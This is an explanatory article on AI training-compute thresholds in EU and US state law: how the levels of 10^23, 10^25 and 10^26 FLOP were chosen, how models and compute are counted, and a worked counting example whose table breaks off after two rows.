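# Setting training-compute thresholds for AI models and counting the models above them

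## What a training-compute threshold is

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or an agreement, above which regulators treat an AI model differently. "Compute" is the arithmetic needed to train a model, which works through large quantities of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters. The European Union sets its main threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, while California, New York and Illinois have all chosen 10^26. Lawmakers use the threshold to pick out, from a very large number of models, the few that deserve a closer look, not to mark the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous.

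### FLOP, and the distance between the lines

Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, but engineers use almost the same abbreviation for a chip's speed in FLOP per second, which causes confusion. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the start of the decade, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

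Training-compute thresholds apply to the total computation used to train a model. A developer who reaches 10^25 FLOP with a thousand chips over a long run is treated the same as one who reaches it quickly with ten thousand. Some rules also set thresholds for rates. The 2023 US executive order separately required reporting of computing clusters that could perform more than a certain number of operations per second, which could apply to a data centre that had never trained a model.

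Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the compute by ten. A run of 10^26 FLOP is ten times as large as one of 10^25 and a thousand times as large as one of 10^23, a lower level also used in EU practice. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold in about twenty months.

Nvidia's H100, the A100's successor, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Real runs fall well short of that because chips wait for data and for each other. If a run averages 40 percent of top speed and lasts 90 days, it needs about 32 chips to reach 10^23 FLOP, which would fit in a few racks. It needs about 3,200 to reach 10^25 and about 32,000, enough for a large data centre, to reach 10^26.

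Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. They assume a rent of $1.80 per H100 per hour, which they call rather optimistic, and their totals also imply that the chips run at around 70 percent of top speed. At 40 percent, the same rent gives about $12.5 million and $125 million. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), written for the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of a run at 10^23 FLOP, the lowest of the three levels, at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. Official documents give higher figures than Heim and Koessler's. The European Commission, in its published answers on general-purpose models, puts a 10^25 run in the tens of millions, and a statement quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis says that companies at the 10^26 level spend hundreds of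 millions of dollars on training. The estimates differ partly because Heim and Koessler leave out salaries and all computing beyond the main run.

These are prices from 2023 to 2025, and the cost of a given amount of arithmetic tends to fall. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that held from mid-2024 to the end of 2026, costs would now be a little under half as high, or between $3 million and $6 million for 10^25 FLOP and ten times that for 10^26. This is an extrapolation, and chip rental prices also move with demand, so the dollar amounts are rough and the ratios between the levels are more reliable.

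### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, and training compute is an indirect but fairly good sign of that. Researchers have found that a language model's error in predicting the next piece of text, called loss, falls in a regular way as training compute rises. These regularities are called scaling laws. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces a chart of 231 language models in which the larger training runs plainly reach lower loss. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on practical tasks, though compute predicts a model's average score across many tests better than its score on any single one.

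Training compute correlates imperfectly with danger because compute only roughly predicts loss, loss only roughly predicts capability, and capability only roughly predicts danger, which also depends on who uses the model and how well society can withstand an attack. Better algorithms weaken the correlation further because they let later models reach the same ability with fewer operations. Techniques that let a finished model use more computation on each answer also weaken it.

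The other advantages are practical, and the most important is probably timing. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer about to use thousands of chips for months has already worked out how many operations the training run will need. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main run begins that the model will cross a given threshold. The American state laws use this by each covering a developer who has started to train a model of the relevant size, even if training is not finished.

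Outsiders can also check the figure in principle. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. However, Erben and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether the EU's AI Act gives regulators any authority to demand such records. And if a developer owns its data centres, there is no cloud provider for a regulator to ask.

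Training compute is also expensive, so a high threshold covers companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff, and spares university groups and most start-ups. California's legislature stated in its findings that it aimed to track the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to game. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular test and lose little by it, but cutting training compute without changing methods produces a weaker model.

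They therefore conclude that a compute threshold should be little more than an initial filter that identifies which models to examine, with the examination then determining what, if anything, the developer must do about them. Other fields of regulation work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a platform with 44 million can also cause harm.

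### The levels in law

The EU uses two training-compute thresholds under its AI Act. The lower, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. It is part of the test for whether a model is general-purpose, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a compressed version of a model counts as general-purpose if the original did. The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds this level "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", and the Act classifies models with such capabilities as having systemic risk. The same article lets the Commission change the threshold. Bertuzzi's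 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update and the Commission had not committed to one. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that amendments that took effect in July 2026 left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

California, New York and Illinois define a "frontier model" in nearly the same words, as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The definition appears in California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the threshold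 by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. All three statutes place heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

None of the three includes the cost of training in its definition. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the training also cost more than $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

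| Law | Level | Standing in December 2026 | What crossing means |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | In use since 2025 | The model meets the compute part of the test for a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | In force | The law presumes high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 1, 2026 | The model is a "frontier model" and its maker a "frontier developer" |
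| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The same two labels, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The same two labels as in California |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | No longer in force (October 2023 to January 2025) | The developer had to notify the federal government |

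The states' starting dates come from three law firms' notices: Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Since then, no compute threshold has applied to AI models nationwide.

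"Frontier" ordinarily means the largest or most capable models of the day, so the models it covers keep changing. The state laws use it for any general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and such a model remains a frontier model no matter how far the field advances.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any fixed threshold will misclassify some models. Over-inclusion means catching a model that does not pose the risk the rule is aimed at. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Rahman and colleagues put its training compute at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If a company repeated that training run today, its model would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and be presumed to pose systemic risk, despite being several generations behind the best models. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this threshold would capture previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk.

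The opposite error is under-inclusion, which means missing a model that does pose the risk. For example, a small company might use better methods than the largest developers had two years earlier to train a model that can give expert help to someone building a biological weapon. If training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold in California's SB 53, the law would not cover the model. The legislature knowingly left this gap. The law's findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed. In the EU, the Commission can partly close the gap by designating a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP.

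Lowering the threshold means missing fewer dangerous models but including more harmless ones, so the right level depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Public trackers

Developers often do not publish their training compute, so most outside counts of models above a threshold rely on a public tracker, a database that lists AI models with an estimate of the compute used to train each one. The main tracker belongs to Epoch AI. Rahman and colleagues described how its staff built the list of models above 10^23 FLOP. They checked the top models in test rankings, collected models with at least a billion parameters from Hugging Face, a site where developers post models for download, and searched the web in fifteen languages besides English. They found many models they had not known about through Baidu, the Chinese search engine. When a developer had not stated a model's training compute,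 they estimated it from public details.

The first edition of Epoch AI's list, in April 2024, had 81 models with estimated training compute above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might have exceeded that level but whose developers had disclosed too little to tell. Anthropic's Claude 3, then among the most capable models in the world, had no estimate. No tracker includes models that a company trains but never announces. An entry on the list also has no legal force, because a developer's duties depend on the number of operations it actually performed, which the developer knows but Epoch AI usually has to infer.

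## How the levels of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP were chosen

President Biden signed the executive order containing the 10^26 threshold on October 30, 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 on December 8. The two thresholds are the powers of ten on either side of the training compute of GPT-4, then the most capable model open to the public, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The surviving texts and briefings make it fairly clear which models each government wanted to cover, but contain very little explanation of why the exact number was the right one.

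### 10^26 in the executive order

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed safety rules for general models that could threaten public safety. An appendix discussed how a law might identify such models before training. It made no definite recommendation, but one simple option it described was to cover every general model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP. The paper's arguments support having a compute threshold, but not 10^26 in particular.

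Two other passages in the paper are consistent with a threshold that high. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no existing general model appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so a threshold that included GPT-4 would have covered a model they were not targeting. They also considered regulating only models likely to be more capable than the best ones already shown to lack dangerous capabilities, which in practice means starting above the existing frontier. The flaw they saw was that a new model could use less compute than a model known to be safe and still be more dangerous, because its developer had a better algorithm or better data.

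The executive order cites no source for its number, so the paper is a plausible but undocumented origin. The White House's intent is better documented. CIO Dive quoted a senior administration official as saying that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and looking ahead to the next generation. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) cites Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who attended a briefing where an official said that the threshold would miss current models but probably include the next generation of leading ones. Scharre's account is second-hand, but it agrees with the CIO Dive quotation. The official quoted by CIO Dive began with "My understanding is", which suggests that the official was passing on a decision made by others.

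The White House also meant the number to be temporary. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models were dangerous enough to report, and 10^26 applied only until the Secretary did so. Scharre told Henshall that experts did not know how to write such a definition. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the number an "arbitrary threshold" for the short term, which is fair if "arbitrary" means that nobody had derived it from evidence of danger at that level.

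Henshall cited Epoch AI's finding that the compute used to train AI models was doubling every six months. GPT-4 was a factor of five below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, which is about 2.3 doublings, or 14 months. At that rate, the first model would have crossed the threshold in May 2024 if we count from GPT-4's release in March 2023, or at the end of December 2024 if we count from the order, three weeks before President Trump revoked the order. According to Heim and Koessler, there was still no official report of a model above 10^26 FLOP in July 2024. The order nonetheless affected companies from the start, because it required them to report ongoing and planned work on models of that size as well as finished ones.

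### 10^26 after the order

The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the order's threshold the first real-world example of its kind, and American lawmakers soon copied it. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California, which used the same 10^26 threshold and added the $100 million cost test. An Associated Press story from that September, which KSL published as *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, reported that no publicly available model yet met both of California's tests. People who had drafted such rules conceded that the thresholds were an imperfect starting point for separating the best existing systems from a more powerful next generation. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected that curing cancer might require a model of that size. His objection applies to any compute threshold, because a model's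 purpose can't be determined from the number of operations used to train it.

Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that 10^26 had "emerged as a standard" for extra scrutiny. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department used the same number in export rules, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rules would have required a licence to export the parameters of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

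California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act kept the 10^26 threshold after both federal uses of it had ended. All three use the executive order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's Act counts only floating-point operations. The shared wording is good evidence that the states took their definition from the order, directly or through SB 1047.

The states did not adopt the original reason for the threshold. In October 2023 the threshold was above the training compute of every existing model, and Belfield understood that governments intended it to rise over time so that it would affect only a small number of systems. By the time Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the largest training runs had already passed 10^26, so the same threshold applied to models already in use, rather than only to models companies were planning, as it had two years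 earlier. The federal government has meanwhile turned to a different method. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model".

### 10^25 in the AI Act

The EU also started from 10^26 FLOP. On November 28, 2023, four weeks after Biden's order, the Spanish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, sent national ambassadors draft rules for general-purpose models. The draft, annexed to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contained the presumption of high-impact capabilities that is now in Article 51, but set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A second automatic test would have covered any model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The timing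 suggests that the drafters borrowed the American number, though the document gives no source for it.

Eight days later, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated December 6, lowered the presumption tenfold, to 10^25. Unlike the November draft, it specified the "cumulative" compute used for training, and it no longer contained the automatic test for business users. According to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which summarises a report by the news site Euractiv, the number of business users instead became one of the criteria by which officials could designate a model individually. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2023), which opposed using compute to measure risk at all, complained that the negotiators had "tightened" the threshold in the last round.

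The compromise text does not explain the change. The most likely reason is that the 10^26 threshold did not fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which in both drafts are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. At 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would have missed every model then on the market, including the most advanced ones, whereas at 10^25 it included GPT-4. Negotiators may also have accepted a lower compute threshold in return for dropping the automatic test for business users, since both changes appear in the same text. This second explanation is a guess, and the first is better supported but still only inferred from the wording.

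Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, writes that compute entered the debate late and that negotiators considered levels from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^21 would have covered GPT-2, a 2019 model whose training compute Belfield puts at 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Kutterer reads the final number as a rough attempt to capture the frontier models of the day. She traces the approach to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, but finds it unclear how the EU's lower threshold relates to the paper's example, or whether "high impact capabilities" means the same as the "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" that Anderljung and colleagues were trying to identify.

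Observers at the time mostly agreed on which models the threshold covered. Fortune (2023) reported on December 9 that, according to experts, only GPT-4 would automatically meet it. On the same day, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) listed GPT-4, potentially Google's new Gemini, and perhaps one or two others. Hacker thought the threshold was too high because it covered so few models.

Official explanations came later and focus on the threshold's purpose. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, treats the threshold as an initial one that the Commission should adjust as technology and industry change. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, from late 2024, gives the aim as capturing "the most advanced models". Neither explains why 10^25 serves that aim better than 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues, the outside experts whom the Commission's Joint Research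 Centre asked to study the threshold, had advice from the Commission's AI Office but could still only infer the reason. They wrote that the number was "likely established" to capture models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones at the time of drafting.

### Including GPT-4 or starting above it

The EU set its threshold of 10^25 FLOP low enough to include the best model of the day. The White House set its threshold of 10^26 FLOP above every existing model but close enough for the next generation to reach. Heim and Koessler describe the same choice in terms of tiers. In mid-2024, they placed models at the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and models above the frontier between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. The EU threshold covered both tiers, while the US threshold covered only the upper one.

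Each method depends on a belief about the models that already exist. Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator who chose 10^25 at that time should have concluded that models like GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra needed oversight. A regulator who chose 10^26 should have believed that no current model had worrying capabilities, even after further training and with access to tools. They cite research suggesting that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained just below 10^26 might therefore come to perform like one trained well above it, so they suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin.

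As officials had predicted, no known model exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP on the day it took effect. The drawback was that regulators had no models above the threshold to examine, and so no direct evidence that danger began at 10^26. If they had chosen 10^27, which is 50 times the training compute of GPT-4, the same six-month doubling would have kept the threshold out of reach for almost three years.

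The EU threshold also did roughly what its drafters wanted, although this conclusion depends on an estimate of GPT-4's training compute, because OpenAI has never published the figure. If the true figure were less than half the usual estimate, GPT-4 would have fallen below 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption would have missed the model that observers took it to cover. The count of one model on the day of the agreement was probably too low. By July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU with an official report of more than 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2, which the start-up Inflection had released two weeks before the deal. They also listed estimates above the threshold for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and the later Inflection-2.5. So the presumption probably applied to about three models when negotiators agreed on it, which is close to Hacker's list.

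The duties attached to each threshold do not explain why the American one was higher. The American order, with a threshold of 10^26, mainly required companies to report their plans, security measures and safety test results. The EU's Act, with a threshold of 10^25, requires developers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If the burden on companies had been the only consideration, the lighter American duties would have come with the lower threshold. The EU's choice is easier to defend because a developer above 10^25 can present evidence that its model does not pose systemic risk. That right was already in the November draft, so negotiators did not add it to compensate for the lower number.

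### Why the numbers are powers of ten

Every level in these negotiations was a whole power of ten, including the range that Kutterer reports. None of the drafters explained this, but the evidence was too weak to justify a more exact figure. The most important data point, GPT-4's training compute, was an outside estimate that could easily have been wrong by a factor of two. Nobody could show that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was dangerous and one trained with 10^25 was not.

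A more precise threshold would also have gone out of date quickly. With compute doubling every six months, a typical leading developer would have crossed a threshold of 2 × 10^25 FLOP only half a year after crossing one of 10^25. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that small differences in how developers count operations are not critical, because the largest runs grow so quickly.

Rounding to a power of ten narrowed the choice. There are only six powers of ten from 10^21 to 10^26, and only 10^25 and 10^26 are next to GPT-4's training compute. A government's decision about whether to include GPT-4 therefore largely determined its threshold. A modest disagreement about that one model led to a tenfold difference between the thresholds in EU and American law.

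The notation also confused people. CIO Dive, Fortune and The Star's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024) reported the thresholds as operations per second rather than total operations. Reaching 10^26 operations per second would take about 100 billion H100 chips running at full speed.

### The two thresholds at 10^23

Two rules use 10^23 FLOP, for unrelated reasons. One is the executive order, which applied it to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins. The order contains no explanation of the number. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, but the drafters set the biological threshold 1,000 times below the general one. By July 2024, researchers had estimated that one biological model exceeded the biological threshold,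 while there was no official report of any model above the general one.

Heim and Koessler doubted that compute thresholds suited biological models. There was little research on whether these models become more capable with more compute in the regular way that language models do, and the quality of the training data seemed to matter much more than compute. A threshold this low could also cover many developers. The biological threshold lapsed with the order, and the three state laws do not include one.

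The EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP began as a parameter count. In the December 2023 negotiations, the Commission proposed a recital under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, could count as general. A version of this is now Recital 98 of the Act. Training compute also depends on the amount of data, so the Commission had to decide how much was typical. Its working paper first suggested 10^22 FLOP, and the final guidelines of July 2025 raised the level to 10^23, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick.

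The effect of that change can be estimated with a common rule of thumb, which is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). By this rule, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. The higher level therefore leaves out a billion-parameter model unless its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, while a model with ten billion parameters reaches it with about 1.7 trillion tokens.

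The Commission's announcement defines a general-purpose model as one that was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (*EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, published by PubAffairs Bruxelles).

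## Deciding what counts as a model and as training compute

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP depends on the counting rules, even when people agree on the underlying figures. One person may count every product a company releases, while another counts only large training runs. They may also disagree about which operations to include in a model's total, and whether to count models that are unreleased, obscure or built for a single task. Laws and public trackers use different rules, so their counts do not measure the same thing.

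### What one model is

Developers typically train a model in several stages. The first, pre-training, is usually the most expensive, and it gives the model general abilities by training it on a very large amount of data. The developer then improves the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. One pre-training run can lead to a chat model, a reasoning model that works through problems at length, and several updates, each with its own name.

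Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts training runs. It treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch AI chose this rule because post-trained variants are numerous and hard to track, but it acknowledges that some of them matter in their own right and that a policy framework might count each one separately.

Epoch AI applies the same rule in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, where all variants and fine-tunes of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B share one entry. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 belong to one product family but have separate entries. The rule is harder to apply when a company keeps its methods secret. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 each have their own entry, although Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, the three should share one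 entry.

The EU reaches a similar result for a single company. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the same provider does to it afterwards is part of the same model. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In its FAQ, the Commission explains that developers often change a model after release and market the result as new, and that nobody has yet found a good boundary between a minor change and a new model. It chose the broad definition for legal certainty, and admits that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model.

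Under this definition, a developer whose model starts below 10^25 FLOP must keep counting the compute used in later training, which could take the model over the threshold. The definition also affects deadlines. Models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 do not have to comply until August 2, 2027, so a version released in late 2026 may still have months to comply if it comes from an old enough training run.

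### When another company changes the model

By contrast, the guidelines treat an outside company that changes a model as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the changes used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original had systemic risk, the law presumes that the new model does too.

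The test is a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number of FLOP would cover minor changes to large models and exclude major changes to small ones. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one third and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

A company that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it must use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, a company that knew this could use ten times as much compute before becoming a provider. The fallback therefore penalises companies for lacking information that the original developer may have withheld.

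*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that compute tests for modifications have a more serious weakness, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A company could also stop training just short of the threshold. The paper's alternative tests, which include the amount of fine-tuning data, the type of change and the size of the company, also have flaws. Company size, for example, is easy to measure but is a poor guide to risk. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the AI Act, which does not clearly define an AI model, so it is unclear whether some modified models are regulated at all. The paper also describes a proposal to treat a modified model as new when its behaviour has changed enough.

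According to the California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047, the vetoed bill would have set a fixed threshold, covering a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, this is close to the EU's threshold of one third of the original training compute. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, the EU's threshold would be about ten times higher than California's.

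The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which became law, counts the developer's later training and other material modifications toward a model's total compute, so a model can become a frontier model after its first release. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model therefore does not appear to qualify.

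SB 53 also requires a public report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. One pre-training run could therefore lead to several reports in California while counting as one model in the EU.

### The inclusionary-by-default proposal

A count also depends on which operations go into each model's total. In the study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues proposed an "inclusionary-by-default" rule, under which computation counts unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. They wanted to avoid a list of named techniques, which would soon go out of date. For any doubtful technique, a developer would ask two questions:

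- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create inputs specific to this model that depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. Developers would estimate the total by two methods and average the results. They could leave out minor operations that together make up less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asked for them. This saves paperwork, but a model whose true total was 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be reported as just under 10^25. Erben and colleagues accept errors of this size because the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

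They advise against exempting safety training because it is hard to separate from training that improves capabilities, and because safety techniques can make a model more capable.

The proposal is in some ways narrower than the rule the Commission adopted. It starts from computation that feeds into parameter updates. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold. For models without systemic risk, they should count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so a model can have one total for the 10^23 threshold and a higher one for 10^25.

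### Which operations count

Everyone counts pre-training as training compute. Reinforcement learning counts too, and it now uses enough compute to matter. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, whereas DeepSeek used roughly 20 percent of R1's compute after pre-training.

Much of the compute used in reinforcement learning can go to generating attempts rather than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. Under the proposal, the search counts as training compute because the games depended on what the system had learned so far.

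In reinforcement learning, another model often scores the attempts of the model being trained. The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train the scoring model but do not specifically mention the compute used to run it. *Thomson* (2026), which reports Thomson 1's compute by the EU's method, includes it, listing the 32 Nvidia B200 chips set aside for scoring in each reinforcement-learning stage as a separate item. Including this compute fits the Commission's general rule, because the scores shape what the model learns.

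The sharpest disagreement is over synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generated. The guidelines count the compute used to generate it unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They argue that auditors would struggle to tell which model produced it, and that the rule should not favour companies that buy such data over those that make their own. They acknowledge that Recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, and the Commission followed the recital.

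In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Neither the guidelines nor the proposal counts the compute used to train the teacher, though the compute used to run it to produce training material can count. A student can therefore gain much of the ability of a 10^26 FLOP model while staying far below 10^25 FLOP itself. According to JD Supra, New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act dropped this provision.

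Both EU documents exclude discarded training runs, even though these can use a lot of compute, because they help the final model only through what people learn from them. The Commission also excludes safety testing and failed experiments in making synthetic data.

Developers can also merge several trained models into one by combining their parameters. The guidelines add up the compute behind all of them. Erben and colleagues would do much the same, counting any shared base model once. The two approaches differ when a developer uses complete models as the starting parts of a larger one. If a developer used ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, the guidelines' wording suggests a total of at least 10^26 FLOP, while Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, giving 10^25 FLOP. They concede that developers could use this default to hide compute.

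| Activity | EU guidelines (10^25 test) | Erben and colleagues | State laws (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data are public | Excluded if reusable | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher or scoring model | Excluded | Usually excluded | Not mentioned |
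| Discarded runs | Excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Merging trained models | All contributing compute counts | Counts, with any shared base counted once | Not mentioned |

### Which models to look at

Public trackers miss models that are never announced, but SB 53 covers a developer's unreleased models too. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The EU covers some models that a company uses only internally. It treats such a model as on the market if the model is essential to a product or service for others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the Union.

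Epoch AI's forecasts include only notable models, those that stand out for citations, training cost, use, performance or historical importance. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. The gap should be smaller near the frontier, where models attract more attention. The forecasts are also based on models with a compute estimate, and only 44 of the 70 notable models from 2023 had one.

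The EU's 10^23 test for general-purpose models covers those that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the test but is not general-purpose, because it does just one thing. A chess or weather model does not meet the test. Video generators can count as general-purpose, although the Commission notes that they typically have a narrower range of abilities than language models. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes three video generators: OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. The state laws apply only to models designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so it is unclear whether they cover video generators.

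Epoch AI searches for models worldwide, while the EU's rules cover only models supplied on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If a developer clearly rules out use in the EU but another company builds the model into a product sold there, the second company becomes the model's provider.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a base model, which it releases for anyone to modify. It then makes a reasoning version, using 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and 0.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It uses another 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning to turn that into a second reasoning version. An outside company fine-tunes the base model with 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP. All four models are publicly available in both the EU and California.

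Without the synthetic data, the totals are 9.0 × 10^25 for the base model, 9.5 × 10^25 for the first reasoning version, 11.0 × 10^25 for the second and 9.4 × 10^25 for the outside company's model. Including the synthetic data raises the totals for the two reasoning versions to 10.1 × 10^25 and 11.6 × 10^25.

| Rule | Threshold | Count | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every released version | 10^25 | 4 | Each total is above the threshold |
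| Epoch AI | 10^25 | 1 | All four come from one pre-training run |
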